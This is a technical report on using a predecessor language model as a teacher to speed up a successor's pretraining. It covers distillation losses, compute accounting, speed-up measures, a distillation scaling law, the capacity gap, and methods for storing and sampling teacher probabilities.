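# Using a predecessor model to speed up the pretraining of its successor

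## What a predecessor can hand on, and how a speed-up is measured

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a large language model, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Developers commonly pretrain from scratch, which means starting from random weights with no help from an earlier model. But a developer usually already has its previous model, and researchers have worked for about twenty years on ways of using one trained network to train another. In this report, the predecessor is the finished model of the earlier generation, whatever its size, and the successor is the model now in pretraining. The practical question is how much sooner a successor with help reaches the level it would have reached from scratch.

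### Pretraining in miniature

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), models range from millions to more than a trillion parameters, corpora often reach trillions of tokens, and pretraining a large commercial model may take months.

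Suppose the corpus contains the words "The boat drifted slowly toward the", and the next token is "dock". To keep the arithmetic short, let the vocabulary hold only four tokens: shore, dock, bridge and spoon. (Real vocabularies run to tens or hundreds of thousands.) The model computes a raw score for each token, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

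A new model has roughly equal logits, so it gives each of the four tokens a probability of about 0.25. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, here −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this penalty over all positions. A lower loss is better, but it cannot fall to zero because the same text can continue in different ways. If writers continue this phrase with "shore" 60% of the time, "dock" 30%, "bridge" 9% and "spoon" 1%, even a model that predicts exactly those proportions would have an average loss of about 0.93 on this phrase.

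Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. One can read it as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, which is 4 for the new model and about 2.5 for the ideal one. Both figures depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so for comparisons across tokenizers, van Duijn and colleagues give bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token.

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. About 2 of these are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, explains these numbers. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much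 compute because training needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and this omission matters more as the context gets longer.

A predecessor that only makes predictions runs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so its help can take little compute, at least when it is no larger than the successor.

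### Four things a predecessor can supply

**Output probabilities.** In distillation, one model (the student) learns from a training signal supplied by another (the teacher). In distillation pretraining, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities during pretraining, with or without the ordinary loss. For a softmax model, the push that one training example gives to each logit is the target probability minus the student's current probability. In the boat example, the corpus target gives "dock" probability 1 and everything else 0, whereas a good teacher provides a full distribution.

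| Token | Student now | Corpus target | Push from corpus | Teacher target | Push from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shore | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| dock | 0.25 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| bridge | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| spoon | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.01 | −0.24 |

Training on the corpus pushes "shore" down exactly as hard as "spoon", even though "shore" is the most likely continuation. These errors average out over enough similar sentences, but the student has to train on all of them first. The teacher has already done that training, so its prediction on a single example can give the student the averaged result.

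*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) makes the same point with images. A classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student model can learn something from that ratio about how the teacher generalises. In the paper's speech-recognition experiment, a network trained in the ordinary way on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of test frames correctly. A network trained on the same 3% with a teacher's probabilities as targets reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% that an ordinary network achieved with the full data. The teacher had been trained on all of the data, so only the student needed less.

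A teacher can also be wrong. Had it given "spoon" a probability of 0.4, the student would have learned that too. Most recipes therefore blend the two targets. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the blend as

L = (1 − α) · L_corpus + α · L_teacher

where L_corpus is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and L_teacher measures the distance between the two models' distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The mixing weight α is the teacher's share, from 0 for ordinary pretraining to 1 for the teacher only. At α = 0.5 the push on "shore" in the table becomes +0.05 and the push on "dock" +0.40.

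**Internal representations.** Each layer between a network's input and its logits turns the text into long lists of numbers, which a student can also learn to imitate. This practice goes back at least to FitNets, a 2015 method that *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) cites as an example of extra supervision at the hidden layers. *Late-to-Early Training* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models by adding a loss term that trains an early layer of the large new model to resemble the last layer of a small finished one. The later layers remain free to improve on what the early ones have copied, and the added term shrinks steadily to zero as training goes on.

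**Weights.** A developer can also skip the imitation and start the successor from the predecessor's parameters. If the successor is bigger, the old weights have to be expanded to fill the larger network. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) does this with HyperCloning, a method that widens a trained model while preserving its predictions. In the boat example, the successor would begin with the predecessor's 0.60 on "shore" instead of 0.25. Most such methods need the two networks to have closely related architectures, which limits how the successor can be designed.

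**Text.** The predecessor can write or rewrite training text, called synthetic data. If it writes the boat sentence, it will choose "shore" about six times in ten, and the successor sees only the chosen word. Each token therefore gives the successor less information than a full set of probabilities would. But the two models don't need to share a vocabulary, and the developer can ask for text on subjects that the corpus covers poorly. According to Lu and Liu, recent industrial models rely mainly on this channel.

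### Compression and succession

Training one model on another's outputs began as a way to save money on running models. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) observed that the best predictors of the day were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large and slow for a search engine or a hearing aid, so they trained small models to imitate the ensembles. Hinton and his co-authors developed the approach and named it distillation. Their purpose was also to give users a lighter model than the cumbersome one trained in the laboratory.

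This is compression, in which a large model helps to make a smaller one. A developer who wants the next generation sooner needs an older, weaker model to help make a stronger one, which we can call succession. People call both distillation, and they often cite evidence about compression in arguments about succession.

Most of the industrial evidence concerns compression. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list several released model families, including Google's Gemma, in which distillation pretraining beat ordinary pretraining. They want small models that are cheap to serve. Compression shortens the wait for the small models in a family, but shortening the time between frontier generations depends on succession. Lu and Liu observe that the best available teacher at the frontier often comes from the previous generation and has fewer parameters or less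 training than the planned student.

A student that copies its teacher perfectly is a success in compression but a failure in succession, because the developer already owns the teacher. The successor has to overtake its teacher during training, and from then on the teacher's errors may hold it back. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes an early attempt that ran into this limit. Distilling small models into larger ones sped up the start of training, but the gains over a whole run were fairly small, and distillation helped for a shorter period when the student was larger. Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, later got a more lasting benefit by using the teacher only early in training.

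Parameter counts alone do not determine which case a project belongs to. Using an old flagship to train a new small model is compression, even though the teacher is a predecessor. A larger model can also be the weaker one if it has trained on fewer tokens. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens had a perplexity of 14.4, against 12.1 for one with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. Weak-to-strong distillation is the usual term for distillation from a teacher that is smaller or less trained than its student.

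### Three measures of speed-up

A speed-up factor is the amount of a resource that a from-scratch run needs to reach a given result, divided by the amount the assisted run needs to reach it. A factor of 1.5 in training steps means the from-scratch run takes 1.5 times as many steps as the assisted run. The factor is hard to interpret without knowing which resource it measures, and three resources are in common use.

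- **Steps** are updates to the successor's weights. They are the easiest thing to count and the most flattering to the method, because a step with a teacher costs more than a step without one.
- **Total compute** is all the FLOP spent to reach the result, including the teacher's forward passes. The predecessor's own training stays out of the sum only because the developer has already paid for it and would have done so anyway.
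- **Calendar time** is the number of days until the result is in hand. It depends on the chips available and on how well the teacher's work overlaps with the student's, and it includes preparation.

A hypothetical run shows how much these measures can differ. Trained from scratch with 4 million tokens per step, the 10-billion-parameter successor from above needs 500,000 steps and 100 days. With a 5-billion-parameter predecessor supplying probabilities throughout, it reaches the same loss after 350,000 steps. Each token now requires 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the student and another 10¹⁰ for the teacher, a sixth more compute than before. Because the teacher also takes up memory, the actual slowdown per step is 20%. Engineers also spend six days connecting and testing the teacher while the chips do other work.

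| Measure | From scratch | Assisted | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 500,000 | 350,000 | 1.43 |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9.8 × 10²² | 1.22 |
| Calendar time, same chips | 100 days | 90 days | 1.11 |
| Calendar time, teacher on extra chips | 100 days | 76 days | 1.32 |

This run could be described as either "43% faster" or "11% faster". The last row assumes that the developer uses extra chips to remove the slowdown entirely, which saves time but leaves total compute unchanged.

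The gaps in published work are smaller, mostly because the teachers are small or are used only early in training. Rawat and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher for the first 36,000 steps of training a 2.8-billion-parameter student. After 146,000 steps, the student passed the average benchmark score that the model trained from scratch reached after 208,000, a factor of 1.42. Steps with the teacher ran 12% slower, so the factor in time was about 1.38. Zhao and colleagues report a factor of up to 1.6 in convergence, but ordinary training had 1.078 times the throughput of their method in the early phase. Even if that slowdown had lasted for the whole run, the factor in time would be about 1.48.

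The measured speed-up can depend more on which result is compared than on which resource is counted. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. In Lu and Liu's runs, doubling the training tokens of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50 to 100 billion lowered its perplexity only from 12.1 to 11.2, a reduction of about 3% in the loss. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute. After 208,000 steps, Rawat and colleagues' assisted model had a loss of 1.863 on held-out text, compared with 1.868 for the model trained from scratch. As a rough estimate, that gap corresponds to perhaps 5 to 10% more compute, far less than the 42% suggested by the benchmark scores. The benchmark figure isn't wrong, but a planner who cares about loss should not use it to plan compute.

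Step counts can also mislead because a developer can reduce them without a teacher, by processing more tokens in each step. Kaplan and colleagues explain that reaching a given loss in the fewest steps requires very large batches, while reaching it with the least compute requires small ones. A critical batch size between the two roughly balances time against compute. Comparing step counts is fair only if both runs use the same batch size, and taking fewer steps saves days only if each step takes about as long as before.

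Forecasters of AI progress watch calendar time. Some expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of improving AI software, with each generation speeding up the next. Retraining is one proposed obstacle to this loop, because many improvements take effect only once a new model is trained with them. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that a leading training run takes about three months and that frontier releases are one to two years apart. It tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the process without stopping it. If predecessors can substantially shorten those three months, retraining would slow progress less than a forecast based on from-scratch training implies.

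## Working out whether a teacher pays for itself

Before training starts, a developer can work out most of the extra compute a teacher will require. This depends on the sizes of the two models, the number of tokens and how long the teacher stays in use. The gain is harder to predict. The most thorough attempt is a scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, which estimates the loss a student will reach with a given teacher. With both calculations, a developer can rule out some plans without a training run, though the law is based on models far smaller than frontier models.

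### The overhead of a live teacher

A live teacher computes its probabilities while the student trains. For each token, a student with N_S parameters needs about 6N_S FLOP of training, and a teacher with N_T parameters needs about 2N_T for its forward pass. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) costs distillation with the same two terms. Relative to the student's own training, the teacher adds

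overhead = 2N_T / 6N_S = N_T / (3N_S)

A teacher used for only the first fifth of the run adds a fifth as much overhead per step on average as one used throughout. If the average overhead is a fraction h of a normal step's compute, the assisted run saves compute only when it needs fewer than 1 / (1 + h) of the steps a from-scratch run would take.

| Teacher's size relative to the student | Overhead, whole run | Break-even share of steps | Overhead, first fifth only | Break-even share of steps |
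|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 11% | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Equal | 33% | 75% | 7% | 94% |
| Ten times | 333% | 23% | 67% | 60% |

A predecessor a third of the successor's size needs to cut training steps by only a tenth to make up for the compute it uses. In compression, a student whose teacher is ten times its size and runs live during training must learn in under a quarter of the usual steps. Once the teacher is more than three times the student's size, its forward passes use more compute than the student's own forward and backward passes.

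For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, N should include only the weights in use. The 2N estimate also leaves out the work of attention and of scoring the vocabulary, which takes up a larger share of the compute in small models, so Busbridge and colleagues use a corrected formula. Relative to its student, a smaller teacher then needs slightly more compute than the table shows, and a larger one slightly less.

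The overhead in time can differ greatly from the overhead in compute. *MobileLLM* (2024), a study of models small enough for phones, used a teacher with 7 billion parameters for students with 125 and 350 million. By the formula, each step should have taken about 20 times the usual compute for the smaller student and 8 times for the larger, but training slowed by a factor of only 2.6 to 3.2. Very small models probably leave much of a chip idle, so the teacher's work added less time than its FLOP implied. (The students still did no better than models trained on the corpus alone, and sometimes did worse.) In the experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the formula gives an overhead of 18% while the teacher was in use, but the measured overhead was 12%. Timing a few hundred steps with and without the teacher gives a better estimate of the delay than either number.

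### Which costs to count

The overhead formula assumes the teacher already exists. For the full total, Busbridge and colleagues add up the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. They define four scenarios according to which of the two teacher terms they count. The totals below are for a student with 10 billion parameters and a teacher with 5 billion, each trained on 2 trillion tokens.

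| Scenario | When it applies | Teacher costs counted | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | The teacher exists and its logits are already in storage | None | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Teacher inference | The teacher exists but still has to process the student's text | Inference | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Teacher pretraining | A new teacher will serve many students from stored logits | Training | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | A new teacher will serve one student | Both | 2.0 × 10²³ |

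A predecessor normally falls in the teacher-inference row. If the developer saved its logits on the same text, the best case applies instead. If the developer trains the predecessor further just to make it a better teacher, that training also counts toward the total.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Teachers and students saw different portions of the English part of C4, a public collection of web pages. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (a mixing weight of 1), so that learning from the corpus's actual next tokens would not obscure the teacher's effect. In separate tests, this did about as well as the best mixture of the two, except when the teacher was particularly weak.

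They first needed to know how each model would do without a teacher. From 73 ordinary runs they fitted the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

L = 1.22 + (3355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452

The constant 1.22 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow.

For distillation they varied the teacher and the student separately. One set of experiments paired six teachers with students of many sizes at several compute budgets. Another fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and training tokens. A third combined ten teachers with five sizes of student. The law they fitted to 697 of these runs is

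L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N_S^p + B / D_S^q)^r

where L_S is the student's loss on real text and the unexplained letters are positive constants from the fit. The other parts are easier to follow in words:

- L_T is the teacher's loss on real text. A student with unlimited parameters and tokens would end up exactly here, because the teacher is all it has to learn from.
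- The last bracket is the student's own limitation, which shrinks with more parameters (N_S) and more tokens (D_S).
- The factors in the middle depend on how the teacher compares with the student. L_alone is the loss the student would have reached from scratch on the same number of tokens. If the teacher is weak by comparison, these factors are close to zero and the student nearly matches it. As the teacher improves they grow, and the student falls further short of it.

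The law does not include teacher size. In their data, a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss. A developer choosing among several old models can therefore compare their losses and, among those with equal loss, use the one that takes the least compute to run. But the result concerns loss on text like the training text. Lu and Liu, who varied teachers over a similar grid, also found that teacher loss predicted the gain on such text, but not on other kinds of text or on benchmarks.

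### When distillation wins

The table applies the fitted constants to a particular plan. It gives the predicted loss of a student with 1 billion parameters, not counting the teacher's compute.

| Student's training tokens | From scratch | Teacher with loss 2.10 | Teacher with loss 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.375 | 2.293 | 2.273 |
| 100 billion | 2.240 | 2.215 | 2.204 |
| 500 billion | 2.163 | 2.170 | 2.152 |
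| 5 trillion | 2.111 | 2.143 | 2.113 |

Both teachers help a great deal at 20 billion tokens. By 500 billion, the weaker one leaves the student worse off than ordinary training would, and by 5 trillion (well beyond the experiments) so does the stronger one. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for every student size, distillation beats ordinary training only up to some number of tokens or amount of compute. A teacher changes how quickly a student learns, but not the best solution available to a network of that size. Given enough data, ordinary training reaches that solution, whereas distillation reaches it only if the teacher suits the student almost perfectly.

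The threshold rises with student size because larger models take longer to exhaust what they can learn from data, but this assumes that the developer can pick a better teacher for a bigger student. With one fixed predecessor, the threshold can fall as the student gets bigger. The law adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, L_T, so a student's predicted loss is always higher than its teacher's. A 10-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would reach a loss of 1.97 after about 190 billion tokens, so the teacher in the last column must have stopped being useful to it by then. The same teacher would give the 1-billion-parameter student a slight advantage over training from scratch until about 3 trillion tokens.

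The law's most important consequence for succession is that a successor that learns only from a weaker predecessor, for the whole of a long run, ends up close to the predecessor's level. Some students in the experiments did overtake their teachers, which the formula cannot reproduce, but with more distillation tokens their loss rose back to the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues suggest distilling at the start of a run and then switching to ordinary training, much as Rawat and colleagues had done, but they leave this to future work.

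The choice of teacher matters more when the teacher's inference is counted. By the fitted formulas, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 1.97 after training on 300 billion tokens. With this model as its teacher, the 1-billion-parameter student learns as much from 100 billion tokens as it would from about 188 billion without a teacher, a speed-up factor of 1.9 in steps. But each step takes 3.3 times as much compute, so the factor in total compute is only 0.56, and the teacher uses more compute than it saves. A 2-billion-parameter teacher trained on 2 trillion tokens has a slightly worse loss of 2.03, but it still speeds up training by a factor of 1.8 in steps. It adds only 67% to the compute per step, so the factor in total compute is about 1.1. In general, when the teacher's inference counts toward the total but its training does not, the best teacher is a small model trained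 for a very long time. Many developers already have one, because they train their small models that way to make them cheap to serve.

These numbers are uncertain because the law fits the data only to within about 1%, and for this student a 1% change in loss is equivalent to about 45% more training tokens. The 7-billion-parameter teacher would not save compute even allowing for a 1% error in its favour, but the law is not precise enough to show whether the 2-billion-parameter teacher would.

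Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distillation needs roughly three quarters of the compute of ordinary training to bring a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4, and roughly half to bring a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2. (Their text says these figures count the compute for both training and running the teacher. This contradicts their finding for that scenario, and the figures fit the case that counts only running the teacher.) A real predecessor would probably save less, for two reasons. First, the calculation allows teachers trained on as many as 10¹⁷ tokens, far more text than anyone has. Second, by their own formula, a 10-billion-parameter model trained from scratch reaches a loss of 2.2 after only about 19 billion tokens, or two per parameter. The estimate for the larger student therefore applies to a very early stage of training, where a teacher helps most.

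If the developer wants only one student and must also train the teacher, ordinary training gives a lower loss for the same total compute at every student size, until budgets become so large that the two methods converge. This is unsurprising because ordinary training already optimises the loss directly, so using a teacher would have to be more efficient to do better. Training a teacher can still make sense if it will teach a family of models or serve users itself.

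### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

Past some point, a stronger teacher can make the student worse, a finding called the capacity gap. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter student always trains on 100 billion tokens and only the teacher changes. With a teacher whose loss is 2.2, the student's predicted loss is 2.250. Improving the teacher's loss to 2.0 lowers the student's to 2.204, but the student's loss rises to 2.214 with a teacher at 1.8 and to 2.245 with one at 1.6, slightly worse than the 2.240 it would reach without a teacher. The strongest teachers in the experiments probably had losses of about 1.9, so the predictions for teachers at 1.8 and 1.6 are extrapolations.

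*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites reports of this effect going back to 2016, and notes that it also occurs when students learn from a teacher's written reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap is in learning ability, which includes how well a model has learned as well as how big it is, and not just in size, as researchers have often described it. Training a teacher for longer can therefore open up a gap even if the teacher stays the same size.

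They support this with a mathematical example. Suppose the right answer is a sum of many patterns. The teacher can represent the first m of them and the student the first n, and each can give its patterns only a limited total strength. While m is smaller than n, the student can copy every pattern the teacher gains, so both improve. Once m exceeds n, the student can't represent the new patterns. Including them still improves the teacher, but it has to weaken its earlier patterns to stay within its limit, and the student can copy only those weakened patterns. The student's error therefore falls and then rises as the teacher improves.

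Busbridge and colleagues found the same curve in a small experiment. They trained simple networks on a puzzle in which some answers required only finding a marker, while others required looking up the value at the marked position and finding its match elsewhere. As the teachers grew, medium-sized students got better up to a point and then got worse. The same happened when the teacher's size stayed fixed and only its training data increased, which is good evidence that the teacher's size alone is not the cause.

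It is less clear that the same mechanism is at work in language models. As the teachers improved, the students' distributions moved further from the teachers', as expected if the teachers were becoming harder to copy. In students with 198 million parameters, the mismatch was largest where the teacher was most confident. Both observations are consistent with this mechanism but don't establish it.

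The capacity gap is unlikely to affect a successor that is larger than its predecessor and trains for longer, because the successor soon becomes the stronger model. The gap matters more when a developer uses the old flagship to teach the small models in the new family. Earlier research suggests either stopping the teacher's training early or passing its knowledge through a model of intermediate size. Stopping early may require almost no extra work, because saved checkpoints from the middle of the old flagship's training can serve as weaker teachers.

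### Is equal compute the right test?

In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) object to comparisons that give ordinary training extra compute to make up for the teacher's. They point out that a teacher's forward passes can run on cheaper, more widely available chips that lack the fast connections needed for training. They also say that developers now save a teacher's logits during its own training run, discarding those from the early phase. They expect high-quality text to run short before compute does. If so, comparing students trained on the same data is more useful than comparing students trained with the same compute.

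These are good arguments about money and calendar time. Logits saved during the teacher's training also reduce total compute, because the teacher had to make those predictions anyway. But they are useful only if the successor trains on the same text with the same tokenizer, and a new generation usually trains on new data. They also come from a teacher that was still improving when it made them.

Storage is another constraint. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that storing full distributions over their vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would take 129 kilobytes per token of text, or 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens would reduce that to about 2 petabytes. Training on these shortened distributions alone raised the student's loss by 0.11, which is large by the standards of the table above. Mixing in the corpus signal, with a mixing weight of 0.7, brought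 the loss to within 0.01 of the loss with full distributions.

The argument about data is harder to judge. If no more text is available, a from-scratch run cannot use the teacher's compute to train on new tokens. It can still use that compute for a larger model or for more passes through the same text, and Busbridge and colleagues cite evidence that up to four passes over C4 are nearly as good as new data. A fair comparison when data is limited would let the from-scratch run do one of these. Goyal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student and its 8-billion-parameter teacher on the same trillion tokens, which isolates the effect of the teacher's signal but leaves out the 267% overhead of running the teacher live.

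Goyal and colleagues also overstate the case they are answering. They name two papers as having argued that distillation has no advantage at equal compute, but both found one under some conditions. The scaling law predicts a gain below the threshold when the teacher already exists. In *MiniPLM* (2024), ordinary distillation beat plain pretraining at equal training compute for the larger students but not the smaller ones. Based on the overhead formula, this may be because the same teacher adds a smaller percentage to a bigger student's training compute. *MiniPLM* proposes using the teacher before training starts, to select the text. This method matched ordinary distillation with 2.2 times less training compute, not counting the compute used to select the text.

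A developer can also run the test directly, either by shortening the assisted run or by lengthening the from-scratch one. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes the first approach. The distilled model trained for fewer steps, to make up for the forward passes of its much larger teacher, Llama 4 Scout, but still averaged 53.74 on a set of benchmarks, against 49.31 for ordinary training. This large gain is the opposite of the earlier *MobileLLM* result. The newer teacher may be the reason, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure. The gain was also measured on benchmarks, whereas the scaling law predicts only loss.

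*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) takes the other approach in its study of a new architecture that learns from a teacher. Its from-scratch models trained on 1.42 to 1.44 times as many tokens, to match all the added compute, including the teacher's. The paper reports that the teacher ran by mistake during a phase that did not use its output, which gave the from-scratch models about 2.5% more tokens than an exact compute match required. An auditor should look for accounting this detailed behind any claim that a teacher saved compute.

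### How far the law is from a frontier run

Training the largest model in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments on the largest number of tokens they used would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Even the 10-billion-parameter successor in the cost table needs three times that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 10,000 times the experimental maximum. Loss has often followed smooth curves over wide ranges of scale, so the general pattern may well hold. The exact thresholds are less certain because they depend on small differences between two fitted curves, and a slight error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way.

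The setting was also narrower than a modern training run. The models shared one architecture and were trained only on English web text, none of it generated by the teacher. Most scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge. The fitted constants depend on the corpus and the tokenizer, so another developer cannot simply reuse them.

A developer can reuse the method. A study of all possible teachers needed hundreds of runs, but a developer with one predecessor already has a teacher and needs to vary only the student's size and number of tokens. Training a series of small students, each with and without the predecessor, would show how quickly the advantage shrinks and whether it is likely to disappear before the planned run ends.

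## Training on the predecessor's output probabilities

In most published cases of distillation pretraining, the student learns only from the teacher's next-token probabilities. Researchers call this logit distillation. It changes nothing but the loss, yet the developer has to settle several things in roughly this order:

1. Choose the teacher, including which version of the old model to use.
2. Make the two models' vocabularies match.
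3. Decide whether the teacher will run alongside the student or process the text beforehand.
4. If it runs beforehand, decide how much of each probability distribution to keep.
5. Set the temperature (explained below) and the mixing weight, using small trial runs.
6. Train on passages of moderate length, then extend the context, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

### Making the two models compatible

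The loss compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token, so both need the same vocabulary in the same order. Even models from one family can differ in their number of outputs. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of whether hidden triggers pass from teacher to student, used the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to teach the 1-billion version. The larger model has 262,208 outputs and the smaller one 262,144. One of the 64 extra outputs stands for image input, and the other 63 correspond to no token. The researchers dropped all 64 and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

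A new tokenizer is a bigger problem. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) chose a 32,000-token vocabulary because they were training only on English. That ruled out the released Gemma models as teachers, so they pretrained their own on 106 billion tokens. A developer who changes the tokenizer between generations has to do something similar or use a method that works across tokenizers.

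The teacher's weights can also fail to load without raising an error. In an early run for *Inherited or Learned?*, the names of the saved weights did not match those the loading code expected, so the software library filled in random numbers for the missing weights. The researchers discarded the run. Measuring the teacher's loss on held-out text inside the new training code before the first step takes little compute and guards against this. A teacher that spreads its probability evenly over 262,144 tokens has a loss of about 12.5, so a mistake like this would be obvious.

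### The loss and its two settings

The blended loss from the start of this report, written out in full for one position in the text, is

L = (1 − α) · [−ln p_S(x)] + α · τ² · Σ_a p_T^τ(a) · ln[ p_T^τ(a) / p_S^τ(a) ]

Here x is the token that came next in the corpus, p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and α is the mixing weight. The superscript τ means that both models' logits are divided by the temperature τ before softmax turns them into probabilities. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens count for more in the loss. In the boat example, the teacher's 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06 at τ = 2. Flattening also weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly τ², which the τ² in the formula offsets.

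An auditor should check that the code applies the temperature to both models. If it does, a student whose flattened probabilities match the teacher's flattened probabilities also matches the teacher at τ = 1. The formula that Goyal and colleagues give divides only the teacher's logits by the temperature, so at any setting other than 1 it trains the student to reproduce the flattened distribution instead of the teacher's original one.

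These settings interact with the learning rate, and bad choices can make a student do worse with a teacher than without one. Guigon and colleagues trained students with and without a teacher over a grid of settings. At 735 million parameters, all but one of the distilled runs reached a lower loss than the matching run without a teacher, but at 123 million, only about half did.

### Live or stored probabilities

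Running the teacher during the student's training needs no storage but slows every step. If the teacher processes the text in advance, several students can use the same stored probabilities, but the developer has to settle the training data early. A prediction depends on all the text before it, so stored probabilities are valid only if each token has the same preceding text in the student's input as it had in the teacher's.

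Storing everything is out of the question for a large run. With 10 trillion tokens, a vocabulary of 262,144 and 2 bytes per logit, the total is

10¹³ × 262,144 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁸ bytes, or 5.2 exabytes.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps 256 entries per token, each with 3 bytes to identify the vocabulary item and 2 bytes for its probability. That takes

10¹³ × 256 × 5 bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes, or 13 petabytes.

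This is about 400 times less, though still a lot of storage.

A developer can also keep the whole distribution by storing the output of the teacher's last layer, a much shorter list of numbers than the logits, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix to recompute the logits during training. *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used this method. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the list has 2,560 numbers per token, so 10 trillion tokens would need about 51 petabytes at 2 bytes per number. A larger teacher has a longer list, and the multiplication has to be repeated every time the student uses the data.

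Reading the data back also takes time. The 10-billion-parameter successor from the earlier example processes 4 million tokens every 17 seconds, so at 1,280 bytes per token it would read about 0.3 gigabytes per second, which a large cluster can manage. A much smaller student processes text far faster on the same chips, so reading the data can slow its training. Google adapted the *T5Gemma 2* models (2025) from Gemma 3, building the smallest from 270-million-parameter networks. It dropped distillation for these models because loading the data added too much overhead.

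### Cutting the distribution without distorting it

Shortening a distribution by keeping only the k most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 introduces a bias. If the developer keeps only the top two tokens in the boat example, "shore" rises from 0.60 to 0.67, "dock" rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and "bridge" and "spoon" drop to zero. The student learns to give too much probability to likely tokens and none to unlikely ones. More training does not help, because the cut removes the same tokens every time the context appears.

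Random sampling avoids the bias. The developer draws tokens from the teacher's full distribution and uses each token's share of the draws as its target. With two draws, the target might be 1.0 on "shore", or 0.5 each on "shore" and "bridge". Each target differs from the teacher's distribution, but the average over all possible draws is exactly 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. At τ = 1, the average gradient on each logit is therefore the same as with the full distribution. Using more draws reduces the noise without changing these averages.

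The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says Google sampled 256 entries per token in this way, but its wording suggests a slightly different target, in which the teacher's probabilities are set to zero outside the sample and rescaled within it. If that is what Google did, rare tokens still get too little weight. A token with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 23% chance of appearing in 256 draws, and when it appears, its target is still only about 0.001. On average, it gets less than a quarter of its proper weight. Using its share of the draws as the target instead would give it the right weight on average.

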